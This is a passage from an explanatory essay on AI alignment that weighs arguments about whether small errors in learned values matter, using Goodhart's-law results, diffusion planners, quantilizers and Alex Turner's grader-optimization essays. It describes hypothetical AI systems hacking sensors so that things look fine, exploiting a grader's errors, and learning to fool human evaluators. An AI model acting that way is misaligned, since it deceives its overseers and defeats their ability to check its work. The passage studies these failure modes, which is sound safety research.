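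Erdil said he would expect d to be very large even between himself and Fernandez. Fernandez agreed, though he guessed that it would be larger still between himself and a random person. If you would be very unhappy even with the future that a friend's values rate highest, then a large d can't show that an AI system's values are worse for you than another human's, which was the comparison that interested Grace. A large d does give you a reason to worry about anyone who has unlimited power and pursues a single set of values as far as possible.

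In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) separated the errors that matter from those that don't. Suppose that a learned function U′ is within some small amount ε of the true function U in every state of the world. Then an agent that maximizes U′ does almost as well by U as an agent that maximizes U itself. The proof takes three steps. Let s be the state that is best according to U, and s′ the state chosen by the agent that maximizes U′.

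1. The true value of s′ is at least U′(s′) − ε, because the learned function is off by at most ε.
2. U′(s′) is at least U′(s), because the agent chose s′.
3. U′(s) is at least U(s) − ε, again because the error is at most ε.

Together these give U(s′) ≥ U(s) − 2ε, so the agent loses at most twice the largest error, however hard it searches. In Fernandez's terms, d is at most 2ε.

Jenner and Treutlein accepted that small differences in values can be harmless, but they expected a learned reward function to be nearly perfect in situations that people easily understand and completely wrong in some others. In one of their examples, an AI system hacks all the sensors that people rely on, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. A reward function trained on human feedback might be right in most normal situations and still give this outcome a high score. They thought Grace's comparisons between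 different people were closer to the harmless kind, since presumably everybody would dislike the hacked sensors if they knew about them. On their account, human values are fragile to mistakes such as confusing the actual state of the world with what people believe about it, but not to small errors everywhere.

To rule out trouble using this proof, a developer would need to know the largest error over all states, but a test on ordinary cases measures something like the average error over the cases tested. In the example with five images, the average error is under 0.001 but the largest is 0.94, so the bound guarantees only that d is at most 1.88, which is uninformative on a scale from 0 to 1.

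Jenner and Treutlein also replied directly to the face analogy, saying it shows only that AI systems can draw good samples from an existing distribution. People will want systems that do better than any human, and nobody has examples of superhuman performance for a system to learn to sample from. The obvious way to go beyond the examples would be to maximize a discriminator's score, but they noted that the image with the highest score from a face discriminator is not a face. They saw no other obvious way to extend the analogy to superhuman performance.

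Their argument is strongest for goals that require a kind of plan nobody has ever made, and weaker for goals that mainly need more work of a familiar kind. A system that planned like a skilled engineer but a thousand times faster would achieve more than any engineer, and might do so using only the kinds of plans engineers ordinarily make.

### One flawed plan in 10,000

A made-up example shows how an error that hardly matters to a sampler can dominate the choices of a maximizer. Suppose the learned value function misjudges one candidate plan in 10,000, giving it a score of 10, higher than any other plan, when it is really worth −10. The function scores the remaining plans exactly right, and their values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent draws n plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score.

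The last column of the table is for a different value function. In this case there are no flawed plans, but the function adds a random error to every score. The errors also follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Number of plans compared | Chance of choosing a flawed plan | Average true worth of the choice, with the rare flaw | Average true worth of the choice, with normal errors |
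|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | −0.001 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.53 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.38 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.98 | 2.90 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −4.90 | 3.44 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | −10.00 | 3.92 |

With a single random plan, the agent has nothing to choose between, and the flaw lowers the plan's worth by 0.001 on average. Comparing a few more plans helps, because the agent nearly always picks a good ordinary one. The average worth of its choice peaks at about 2.5 with a few hundred plans and then falls. By 100,000 plans, the agent is almost certain to carry out a flawed one. Someone who tried the agent with 10 plans and then with 100 would see a clear improvement and might reasonably expect that adding more plans would keep helping.

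The example assumes that flawed plans exist, that the search can reach them, and that they score higher than everything else. The argument fails if any of these assumptions is false.

Whether a learned value function for futures would have such flaws is an empirical question that the example can't settle. An agent that gets its plans from a source that never produces flawed ones is safe from them, however many plans it compares. But drawing plans at random may make the flaws look harder to reach than they are. A program that can work out which small changes would raise a plan's score can move toward a flawed plan without first drawing 10,000 others.

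The result depends heavily on how high flawed plans score. Suppose that they are still worth −10 but score 3 instead of 10. The chance of choosing one is about 2.5% when the agent compares 1,000 plans, but less than one in a million when it compares 10,000, because some good ordinary plan then almost always scores above 3. A harder search therefore makes the agent safer. So Soares's objection requires that the function score some bad plans above the best good ones, not merely that it make mistakes. Any one mistake is unlikely to be that large, but a learned function may make very many kinds of mistakes, and the search will choose a bad plan if any one of them gives it the highest score.

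### When the errors are small and normal

In the table's last column, every score is a little wrong, yet the agent chooses a better plan each time the number of plans increases. High scores are partly luck, so a plan that scores 4 is worth only 3.2 on average. But that is still better than a plan that scores 3, which is worth 2.4 on average. The agent gets about 89% of what it would get with perfect scores, no matter how many plans it compares.

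An agent that compares 10,000 plans does far better with the function that has normal errors than with the one that has the rare flaw, but an ordinary test of accuracy would favor the one with the rare flaw. Over a large random sample of plans, its scores have a correlation of about 0.98 with true worth, compared with about 0.89 for the function with normal errors.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, modeled the measure as the true value plus an error. They showed that the effect of optimizing the measure depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. For normally distributed errors that are independent of the true value, the correlation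 between the measure and the true value among the top-scoring options shrinks toward zero, but extremely slowly. If the errors have a tenth of the spread of the true values, the measure remains a useful guide until one selects roughly the best option in 5 × 10^21.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allowed the error to depend on the true value. With a for the variance of the true value, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance (which is positive if they tend to rise together), the average true value of options that score above a high threshold m is approximately

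(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

In the last column of the table, a is 1, b is 0.25 and c is 0, so the average is about 0.8m and rises with the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the true value keeps rising even as its correlation with the score among the top options vanishes. They assume that b is smaller than a. If the errors instead vary more than the true values and tend strongly enough in the opposite direction (c below −a), the fraction is negative, and a harder search makes the outcome worse even though the errors are normally distributed.

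Errors with heavier tails change the result. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers what happens when an agent accepts any option whose score exceeds a threshold, and the threshold rises without limit. If the errors are independent of the true value and very large errors are rare enough, the average true value of the accepted options also rises without limit, as long as true value has no upper bound. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential function, and the true values have a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value falls back to that of an option chosen at random.

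To see why, suppose that an error above 10 has a probability of 1 in 100, while a true value above 10 has a probability below 1 in 10^23. A score far above the normal range of true values then almost certainly comes from a huge error, which is unrelated to whether the option is good. For errors of this sort, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting too strictly can do harm even when the measure looks excellent. By their rule of thumb, if the correlation between measure and goal is 0.99, the strictest safe selection is the top 14% of options. Safely selecting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

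Soares feared a worse outcome than an agent whose choices are no better than random. That outcome requires the largest errors to occur on options that are actually terrible, as in the example with flawed plans. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has its heaviest tail where true value is lowest. The true value of the top-scoring options then falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi gave a milder case, in which large errors tend to accompany small true values and a harder search lowers the true value to its minimum of zero.

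These results make the disagreement more specific, because small, normally distributed errors support Grace's side while large errors on terrible options support Soares's. Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of heavy tails in two openly available reward models, networks that learn from human comparisons to predict which output people will prefer. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random text fragments, and used one of the two to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, though one for random text was ambiguous. They also ran a program to search for high-scoring text, and the scores it reached were not extreme.

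That is some evidence against enormous errors in those two models, but random sampling is a weak test for rare errors. If one text in 10,000 had a serious flaw, 16,000 samples would contain none about a fifth of the time, and at a rate of one in a million they would almost always contain none. A flawed text can also win a search by scoring even slightly higher than the best good text. Kwa and colleagues' reassuring theorem requires errors to be independent of true quality, and they themselves thought that real errors probably are not.

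## The reply that agents can plan by sampling

In all of these models, an agent compares options by score and picks a high-scoring one. Grace's defender on LessWrong expected capable agents to plan differently, and called Soares's analogy confused because the best image generators don't search for the most face-like picture. The defender argued that a diffusion model never begins to maximize face-likeness, however much computing power you use to run it. Training the generator further makes its images more realistic, while further training of the recognizer that steers it makes them match their descriptions better.

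The defender replied to the commenter with the essay example that the way to get a really good essay is to sample from the distribution of good essays. This requires being able to write the sort of essay people write, and to tell which ones are good. A recognizer can only tell which ones are good. A face recognizer, for example, learns the boundary between faces and other things, which is much less than a generator has to learn about what faces look like.

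An agent could plan in the same way. One network would learn the distribution of realistic trajectories, meaning sequences of situations and actions. Another network, the counterpart of the image recognizer, would score how well a trajectory meets the goal. The agent would then sample from the trajectories that are both realistic and likely to meet the goal. The defender wasn't sure whether anyone had tried this, but guessed that somebody was working on it. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) had described such a planner five months before the discussion.

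### A realistic picture of a corpse

The defender thought that people who worry about such a planner should imagine a superb image generator steered by a recognizer too weak to tell a good result from a bad one. If you asked it for a happy person, you might get a perfectly realistic picture of a corpse. A grotesque face, by contrast, would correspond to a plan that could not work, which the defender didn't consider dangerous.

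This is a better analogy for a planner that samples, but it isn't comforting. Anyone can see at once that a grotesque face is wrong, while a realistic plan with a terrible outcome would succeed. Such a plan could easily include the hacked sensors in Jenner and Treutlein's example, since hacking a sensor is realistic. If the defender is right, we should worry about the scorer's mistakes about things that could really happen.

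The defender may also have underestimated the risk of unrealistic plans. An agent that starts a plan it can't finish might do damage before it stops.

A critic in the same discussion asked how much anyone would trust an image generator with a description unlike those in its training. It would make a good attempt but often wouldn't produce the picture the user had in mind, which is why people practice writing prompts. The defender answered that a planner's goal would probably be a single number instead of text. A number removes the ambiguity of language, but the planner would still aim for the wrong thing if the number were wrong.

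### Turning up the guidance

Developers of image generators steer them with a technique called guidance, which has an adjustable strength w. In its idealized form, guidance changes the distribution that the program samples from:

p_w(x) ∝ p(x) · p(y|x)^w

Here x is an image or a plan, and p(x) is the prior, the probability that the generator would produce x without steering. p(y|x) is the recognizer's estimate of the probability that x fits the request y, such as "a happy person" or "the robot reaches the exit". The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to"; the results have to be rescaled to add up to one.

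With w = 0 the second factor is always 1, so the request has no effect and the program samples ordinary images. With w = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, and the program samples images in proportion to how probable they are given the request. As w grows, the recognizer's score matters more relative to the prior, and in the limit the program produces only the top-scoring image.

The five images from earlier show how gradual this is. If we use the recognizer's scores as p(y|x), the tangle of eyes and noses comes up 0.1% of the time without guidance, 0.12% at w = 1, 0.4% at w = 10, 19% at w = 50 and 97% at w = 100. So a planner that samples can be anywhere on a scale from plain sampling to maximizing.

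A second made-up example shows what this can do to a plan's worth. Suppose that plans differ only in one quantity x, perhaps how ambitious they are, and that ordinary plans follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The logarithm of the learned score rises by 1 for each unit of x. (A real probability could not keep rising forever, so this is only a score.) Guidance multiplies the bell curve by e^(wx), which moves it without changing its shape:

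exp(−x²/2) · exp(wx) ∝ exp(−(x − w)²/2)

The guided plans therefore have a mean of w. Suppose also that the true worth of a plan is 3 − |x − 3|. For x up to 3, worth equals x, which is the logarithm of the learned score. Above 3, worth falls at the same rate as it rose. So the score is exactly right for 99.87% of ordinary plans and wrong about the rest.

| Guidance strength w | Average log-score | Share of plans above x = 3 | Average true worth |
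|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.3% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 2.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 99.9% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 10 | almost 100% | −4.0 |

Conditional sampling, at w = 1, gives a safe but modest improvement. Stronger guidance does better until w = 3. Beyond that, the plans are over-optimized, meaning that the learned score keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. At w = 6 the plans are no better than unguided ones but score far higher, so someone who could see only the scores would have no reason to stop at w = 3.

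Sampling at w = 1 is not always mild. Janner and colleagues weight each plan by the exponential of its total reward, so measuring reward in units half as large, which doubles every reward number, has the same effect as doubling w. In the earlier case, one plan in 10,000 scores 10 but is really worth −10. At w = 1, a flawed plan gets about 22,000 times the weight of a plan that scores 0, and sampling returns a flawed plan 57% of the time. Whether sampling protects an agent therefore depends on how widely the scores are spread, as well as on w.

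### What guidance does in practice

According to *Generative Models*, plain conditional samples (w = 1) often match the request too loosely, so developers of image generators typically choose a strength above 1. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) write in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that such samples also tend to look incoherent, even from large models, for reasons that remain unclear. So the pictures that have impressed people were usually made by pushing harder toward a score than conditional sampling does.

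This partly supports the commenter who gave the essay example and pointed out that guidance does optimize for face-likeness, within limits set by the prior. It doesn't make Soares's remark an accurate description of image generators, because at the usual guidance strengths the prior still keeps faces looking like faces.

The program applies guidance while it removes noise. In each round, it works out which small change to the noisy image would make the image more probable, and which small change would raise the recognizer's score. It multiplies the second change by w and adds the two:

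step = (uphill direction of log p(x)) + w · (uphill direction of log p(y|x))

Early versions needed a separate recognizer that could handle noisy images. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) removed that need by training one network to denoise images both with and without the request. The difference between the network's two predictions supplies the second direction. In both versions, raising the guidance strength makes individual images clearer but reduces variety, much as happens when a generator keeps to its most probable outputs.

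Bradley and Nakkiran proved that this procedure does not, in general, sample from p_w. The formula is for finished images, but the program applies it to noisy images in every round. Sharpening a distribution and then adding noise gives a different result from adding the noise first.

In their simplest counterexample, an "image" is a single number. Ordinary images have a variance of 2, and images that fit the request have the same mean and a variance of 1. At w = 5, the formula gives a variance of 0.33. The sampler that Ho and colleagues introduced, which adds fresh noise in each round, produces 0.22, and a common alternative that adds none produces 0.06. Both samplers therefore produce images that are more tightly concentrated than they should be. The choice of sampler also affects the result with guidance, though it makes no difference without it. In another example, where ordinary images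 fall into two separate clusters, guidance also moved the average to the wrong place.

They then showed that, in the limit of very many small rounds, the fresh-noise sampler instead alternates between ordinary denoising for the request and Langevin steps (uphill moves with random jolts) toward a sharpened distribution of strength 2w − 1. At w = 5, that strength is 9. The table above is therefore a guide to the direction in which guidance pushes, but it can't be used to predict how a particular program will behave at a particular strength.

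*Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) examines what the separate recognizer contributes. Stronger guidance pushes the path from noise to image further from the recognizer's decision boundary, and so away from anything it classifies with low confidence. Different recognizers can produce entirely different paths. This gives some support to Soares's worry, because strong guidance makes the output depend more on the peculiarities of the recognizer used.

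### Robots that plan by diffusion

Janner and colleagues began with a problem much like the one Soares had in mind. The usual way to plan with a learned model is to train a network to predict the result of each action, then have a program use it to search for the best sequence of actions. They reported that this rarely works as described, because powerful search programs exploit the network's errors. The resulting plans often resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network.

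Their planner, Diffuser, treats a plan as a grid of numbers with one column for each time step, containing the situation and the action at that step. It makes a plan as follows:

1. Fill the whole grid with random noise.
2. Remove a little noise from all the time steps at once.
3. Shift the plan slightly toward a higher reward, as predicted by a second network, with an adjustable guidance strength.
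4. Set the first situation in the plan to the robot's actual situation.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left, carry out the first action, and plan again.

When a task has a definite end point, Diffuser doesn't need the reward network. The program fixes the start and the goal in the grid, and the diffusion network fills in the rest, as an image generator fills in a missing part of a photograph.

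Diffuser solved a set of simulated mazes this way, averaging 119.5 on a scale where a reference expert gets 100. The best earlier method in the comparison got 47.0. In a set of simulated walking and running tasks, where Diffuser did use the reward network, it averaged 77.5, close to the best earlier method's 78.9. So its large advantage came in the mazes, where there was no learned score to exploit.

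Janner and colleagues also used the trained Diffuser network as the prediction model inside a conventional search program, which then did no better than random. This is their closest experiment to a direct comparison of sampling and searching with the same learned model, and sampling did far better. However, a search program of the same type averaged only 16.2 in the mazes even with an exact model of them. The difficulty of long searches may therefore have contributed to the failure with the Diffuser network, and not only errors in the model that the search exploited.

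Later planners partly returned to selection. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained and tested more than 6,000 diffusion models on robot tasks. They found that guidance could do worse than the simpler method of sampling several plans without guidance and having a critic network pick the best. In mazes for a simulated ant robot, their planner scored an average of 83.2, compared with a published 13.3 for Diffuser. In simulated kitchen tasks, the averages were 83.8 and 54.1. Selection explains only part of the improvement, because they also changed the type of network, let plans skip several time steps at once, and used a separate network to choose the actions.

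Picking the best from a long enough list of samples would bring back the problem of maximizing, and a similar problem can appear even with short lists. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) points out that the critic rates how desirable a plan is in the long run without checking whether the robot can carry out its first step. The top-scoring plans may therefore begin with an implausible move, which makes the robot's behavior brittle as it replans. The paper suggests treating feasibility as a signal separate from value.

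Guidance causes similar trouble when it pushes plans away from the training data. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (Lee and Choi, 2025) traces this to how developers train the reward network. A half-noisy plan could still turn into many different finished plans. The network learns to predict their average reward, but sampling from the intended distribution requires an estimate that gives more weight to the plans with higher rewards. If half the possible finished plans would earn 0 and half 4, the network learns to predict 2, while the correct value for guidance is about 3.3.

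Lee and Choi proved that the resulting error in the guidance direction can grow at least as fast as the square root of how many numbers a plan contains. The error can therefore be largest in long plans for robots with many joints. The program multiplies the direction, and so its error, by the guidance strength. Their remedy strengthens the prior. After each guided step, the program finds the training plans most similar to the current one and moves the plan back onto a simple surface that approximates them. They reported better results on standard benchmarks, particularly in the ant mazes.

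*Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) describes the same compromise. A developer has to choose a guidance strength that balances the goal against the realism of the trajectory, and planners often produced detours or impossible paths when someone added a new intermediate goal after training. Grace's defender said much the same in 2022, writing that turning up the score gives higher-value but increasingly unrealistic trajectories.

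In these experiments, optimizing the score too hard mostly causes the harmless failure that the defender predicted, in which a simulated robot attempts something impossible. The benchmarks could hardly have revealed the other kind of failure, the counterpart of the realistic corpse, because their rewards define success, so a robot that really reaches the goal square has succeeded. Finding that kind of failure would require testing a planner on a goal that a learned score gets wrong.

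### What staying typical costs

The commenter with the essay example accepted that a prior keeps images realistic, but said it does so by favoring typical images over better ones. This does little harm with faces, because a good picture of a face is also a typical one. The commenter thought it would ruin a planner for a superintelligent agent, since most good futures would seem very strange to people today. People also can't model whole futures accurately, so in practice the prior would cover plans instead of outcomes, and would rule out any plan too different from what people have done before.

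As an example, the commenter predicted that if developers trained a diffusion model on every kind of image except those with faces, it would be very fiddly or impossible to use guidance to get good faces from it that aren't weird and nightmarish.

The formula suggests why. If the prior gives real faces a probability of exactly zero, then p(x) · p(y|x)^w is also zero for them at every strength w. A real network would probably give them some tiny probability. But if the recognizer scores a false face as highly as a real one, and the prior makes the false face a thousand times more likely, it stays a thousand times more likely at every strength. More guidance doesn't help because it changes the relative probability of two images only when the recognizer scores them differently.

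Nobody in the discussion tried the experiment, and diffusion planners offer mixed evidence about it. Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on straight paths, and it produced V-shaped paths by joining two straight ones where they crossed. They also tested one trained model on three block-stacking tasks that led to situations absent from its training. It averaged 54.4 out of 100, while the better of two earlier methods got 8.1. So a prior allows new combinations of familiar pieces. But *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* notes that pretrained planners tend to favor trajectories like those in their training data over new combinations. A model trained on images without eyes or mouths would also lack the pieces it needs to make a face.

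The defender replied that people have little trouble planning for strange future situations. That seems right, and it suggests that an agent's ability to plan by sampling depends heavily on what the prior covers. Putting a person on the moon was unlike anything people had done before, but it consisted largely of familiar work such as calculation, welding and testing. It would therefore be more probable under a prior over short stretches of work than under a prior over whole projects.

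Like Jenner and Treutlein, another critic thought an agent that samples from human actions could not go beyond the plans people would think of. The critic added that the agent would also copy people's mistakes.

The same limit can count in favor of safety. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* argues that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did would accept human extinction. A sufficiently advanced system that imitates humans would therefore very likely not take control and then cause or allow extinction. This is a good argument about one system that acts as one person would, but it is weaker for a million fast copies working together, because no human has ever been in that position to provide behavior to imitate.

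The reply also assumes that the system learns to act like a human. The critic worried that it might instead learn to produce whatever looks human to its evaluators, since a system that can model human actions could also model human evaluators. The critic didn't expect this with faces, because fooling the evaluators would be more complicated than drawing the face. The defender answered that nobody had yet seen this happen in a system that learned to play the video game Minecraft by imitation and reinforcement, but that is weak evidence about systems that can model their evaluators in detail.

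### Choosing at random from the best plans

A quantilizer is one way to go beyond typical human behavior without searching for the maximum. It ranks the plans that a prior would produce and picks one at random from the top fraction, such as the best 1%. If the prior is the distribution of human actions, the agent chooses from the better things a person might have done.

In the earlier prior, one plan in 10,000 is flawed and scores above everything else. The top-scoring 1% of plans therefore includes all the flawed ones, which make up 0.01% ÷ 1%, or 1%, of that group. A quantilizer that samples from this group carries out a flawed plan 1% of the time. The ordinary plans in the group are worth about 2.67 on average and the flawed ones −10, so the quantilizer's choices have an average true worth of 0.99 × 2.67 − 0.01 × 10, or about 2.5. This is close to the best average achieved by picking the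 highest scorer from a fixed number of plans.

More generally, a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q can make any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the prior. With q at 1%, it can multiply the risk of choosing a flawed plan by at most 100. Extra computing power doesn't change this limit, whereas an agent that always takes the highest-scoring plan gets more dangerous the more plans it compares. The limit also holds however high the flawed plans score, because the quantilizer uses only their rank. That is a considerable advantage over sampling with exponential weights, which returned a flawed plan 57% of the time in the same example.

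A developer still has to choose q well. Sampling from the top 0.1% of plans selects a flawed one 10% of the time, and sampling from the top 0.01% selects one every time. Even if each decision has only a 1% chance of a flawed plan, an agent that makes 100 independent decisions has about a 63% chance of selecting at least one, which is too high if a single flawed plan would be catastrophic.

The critic who raised the limits of imitation also objected that a quantilizer could select the plan "build an expected utility maximizer." A human might well try this plan, so a prior based on human actions would not make it very unlikely, and it might score highly. The resulting machine would have no limit on how hard it searched. The general bound still holds, but how much protection it gives depends on the prior. If one human plan in 1,000 were of this kind and all of them ranked in the top 1%, a quantilizer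 sampling from that 1% would choose one 10% of the time.

### Retraining the planner and the scorer

The defender's main answer to the charge that sampling limits an agent was that the agent's training data need not come from people. The agent could learn a model of the world, use it to simulate the results of various plans, and train the planner on those simulated trajectories, called rollouts. As the planner improved, its own plans would join the training data. It could then learn to do things that no human had done, while the world model kept the plans realistic.

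This would probably make the agent more capable, but it gives up the safety argument from imitation, because the prior no longer describes human behavior. It can also remove the prior's protection against errors in the score. The defender acknowledged that the planner's trajectories would become increasingly biased toward the goal, since nobody would want to spend much computing power on rollouts that lead to bad futures. The defender thought developers could adjust for this bias.

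The bias can be large. In the example where ordinary plans have a mean of 0, suppose the planner samples at w = 1, retrains on the plans it sampled, and repeats the process. Each round raises the prior's mean by 1, so after ten rounds the mean is 10. Each step looks like mild conditional sampling, but the final plans have the same distribution as plans sampled from the original prior at w = 10, and their average true worth is −4. A world model would not prevent this, because it checks whether a plan is possible, not whether it is good.

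The defender also replied that developers would improve the scorer along with the planner, and that criticism assuming a fixed scorer was close to attacking a straw man. Developers could also keep the agent in a simulated environment during testing, and spend far more time generating and evaluating plans than carrying them out. The defender was encouraged that image networks could recognize images at a superhuman level long before they could generate realistic ones. If plans are similar, judging them may be easier than making them.

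If the scorer in the example learned the true worth of plans above x = 3, its log-score would be 3 − |x − 3| everywhere, and guidance at w = 10 would produce plans with an average worth of about 2.9 instead of −4. That average is higher than the incorrect scorer achieved at any guidance strength. With the corrected scorer, stronger guidance would do no harm.

But correcting the scorer requires accurate judgments of plans above 3, and only about one ordinary plan in 740 is that high. For a robot in a maze, the simulator supplies these judgments automatically by showing whether the robot arrives. For plans that would reshape a society, a simulator could at best show what would happen, and people would still have to decide whether they wanted it.

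## Turner's argument that an agent can hold values without maximizing a score

Improving the scorer along with the planner works only if the scorer stays ahead. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone could ensure this for a very capable agent. In essays from late 2022, he advised against building agents that aim for a high score. He thought an agent could instead care about what the score was meant to measure, much as people care about things, and that its values then wouldn't have to withstand a hard search for high-scoring plans.

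### An agent that aims at a grade

Turner was criticizing a design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. A learned value function could serve as the grader. Suppose developers want diamonds, so the grader predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce, and training fully succeeds in making high ratings the actor's only goal. Turner called this grader optimization. If some plan would cause the grader to mistakenly give it an enormous rating, the actor prefers that plan to any plan that makes diamonds, and a clever actor will search for such a plan.

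Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an actor as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. Grace's defender had hoped that plans would be easier to judge than to make. Turner answered a similar hope by saying that this stops being true when the maker knows how you judge plans and is trying to fool you.

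On this view, the complexity of the goal hardly matters. Turner expected the design to fail for planting flowers or petting dogs as well as for human values, which is a different diagnosis from Yudkowsky's. He granted an exception for a grader that gives full marks to one exact plan and zero to everything else. Nobody can fool that grader, but writing it requires already knowing the plan.

The term "grader optimization" describes what a trained agent wants. An agent trained with a grader can still want something other than high grades. The grader also doesn't have to exist as a machine that the agent could tamper with. An agent that looks for the plans Albert Einstein would have rated highest, if he had a while to think, is also a grader optimizer.

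### Two children

Turner's main example is a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. In one version of the story she gets him to care about working hard and behaving well. Turner calls this boy value-child. In the other version he cares about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, and Turner calls him evaluation-child. The boys start out alike and then diverge:

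1. At first both of them study. Evaluation-child imagines how his mother would rate each plan and picks the best-rated one, while value-child drops any plan that involves slacking.
2. Evaluation-child gets to know his mother better. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she slightly overrates plans that put her son near the gym. He starts working a little less and spending more time there.
3. Once he is far smarter than she is, he studies his mental model of her for weaknesses. He finds that if he scribbles strange symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at a certain angle, the model returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. He has no further reason to study.
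4. Value-child, who is now just as smart, has no reason to look for such a trick, because it involves no hard work.

But value-child also has to judge plans, and his own judgment must have weaknesses. To explain why he doesn't exploit them, Turner described the boy's first morning at school. His friends are talking about a video game. He predicts that he will still be thinking about it in math class and will learn less. Because he wants to work hard, he looks for the cause, which is the conversation, so he asks a friend about a homework problem and starts to walk away. He never asks himself which plan would give him the strongest sense of having worked hard.

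Turner thinks of a value as a large collection of learned influences on decisions. Someone who likes candy might have thousands of them, such as reaching for candy in plain sight, or planning to get some when hungry. If the person stopped salivating at the word "candy", they would still like candy. The phone number comparison fails for a value like this, because you can get many of the influences wrong and still have the same value. Turner also thinks that "maximize my candy value", taken literally, makes no sense, because the person's brain may contain no number to maximize.

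A reflective agent can also choose what to think about. An agent that wants diamonds can predict that imagining a superintelligent persuader in great detail might convince it of something false and leave it with fewer diamonds, so it thinks about manufacturing methods instead. Turner thought people avoid the worst errors in their own judgment in a similar way.

Turner accepted that such an agent could still make serious mistakes. He agreed with a commenter that value-child might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. But he argued that value-child would make this error by accident, whereas evaluation-child looks for errors on purpose.

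### What a person who likes faces looks for

In a comment on Grace's essay, Turner wrote that Soares's remark about the maximally face-like image seemed confused. He took Soares to mean that an AI's concepts have to give reasonable results even when pushed to their extremes. Turner answered that agents don't choose plans by maximizing the activation of their own concepts. In his view, agents use their values to optimize the world, and the values aren't themselves the target of optimization. For example, he said he wasn't looking for the romantic relationship that would most strongly activate his concept of an awesome relationship.

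The same goes for someone who likes faces. They might paint portraits or visit friends, using their brain's face recognizer all the time. Some image probably excites that recognizer more than any real face does, and another commenter expected it to look pretty eldritch. But a person who misses a friend's face has no reason to seek out that image. If a powerful agent liked faces in this way, Soares could be wrong about what it would do even if he is right about the image.

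Turner conceded in the same comment that if he considered a plan that maximally activated his concept, he would be very inclined to pursue it. He is protected because he isn't likely to think of such a plan, but that protection is weaker when somebody else does the searching. Food companies, for instance, test many recipes to find the ones people can't resist, and their customers overeat without looking for an irresistible snack. Turner acknowledged that adversaries can exploit an agent's values. He added that one value can exploit another within the same mind, as when someone's taste for luxury leads them to justify buying a golden laptop as a way to help people by stimulating the economy.

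### Whether strong selection brings the problem back

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that an AI system that does useful things must act on very strongly selected plans, however it thinks. If the selection favors something slightly different from what people want, the results will be bad. A realistic agent that considers only two or three plans still has this problem, because some earlier process selected those plans and may have selected for the wrong thing.

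Shah also asked how the mother gave her son the right value in the first place. She might have ended up with "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things that require hard work, and so takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, a developer might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward an agent for a plan that produced them, and the agent would then come to value pictures. Or the agent might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks and eventually fill the universe with quartz.

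Turner answered that the two designs differ in how hard they are to get right. Even if both work as intended, an actor that cares only about an honest diamond grader's ratings won't make diamonds, whereas an agent that values diamonds will. He also thought values could tolerate errors that a grader can't. He expected that a fanatic who loves pink diamonds and one who loves white diamonds would both produce diamonds if they were made superintelligent.

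The pink and white diamonds resemble the small errors that Grace expected, while the quartz resembles Yudkowsky's omissions. Turner argues persuasively that an agent can lose one of its thousands of candy or diamond habits without much harm. But Shah worried about habits that training adds by mistake, which steer the agent toward the wrong thing. Turner's argument gives no reason to expect those habits to be rare.

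Shah also disputed the other half of the comparison, arguing that a grader only has to be good enough that the agent can't exploit its remaining errors. It could examine all the reasoning behind a plan instead of just the finished plan, and reject any plan that would make the agent smarter without also improving the grader. He thought developers would need much the same tools to notice that they had instilled the wrong value, so avoiding graders would save them little work.

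Another commenter argued that if the programmer's concept of a diamond differs from the agent's, the agent may seem to the programmer to be exploiting a loophole when it is only finding a clever way to make what it considers diamonds. Leaving the programmer out of the analysis hides this conflict but doesn't remove it. The commenter also thought Turner was really objecting to simple graders that never change. A grader could consist of a billion patterns, each with its own grade, and rate a plan by a weighted average of the patterns it matches. It would survive losing a few patterns, just as a person survives losing a candy habit.

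After talking with this commenter, Turner blamed his unclear writing for much of the disagreement. He hadn't meant that every agent with a grader is a grader optimizer. If you think of five things to do with your brother and choose the one that sounds most fun, you are using a grader. You would be a grader optimizer if your main or only goal in life were to find the plan you would rate as the most fun.

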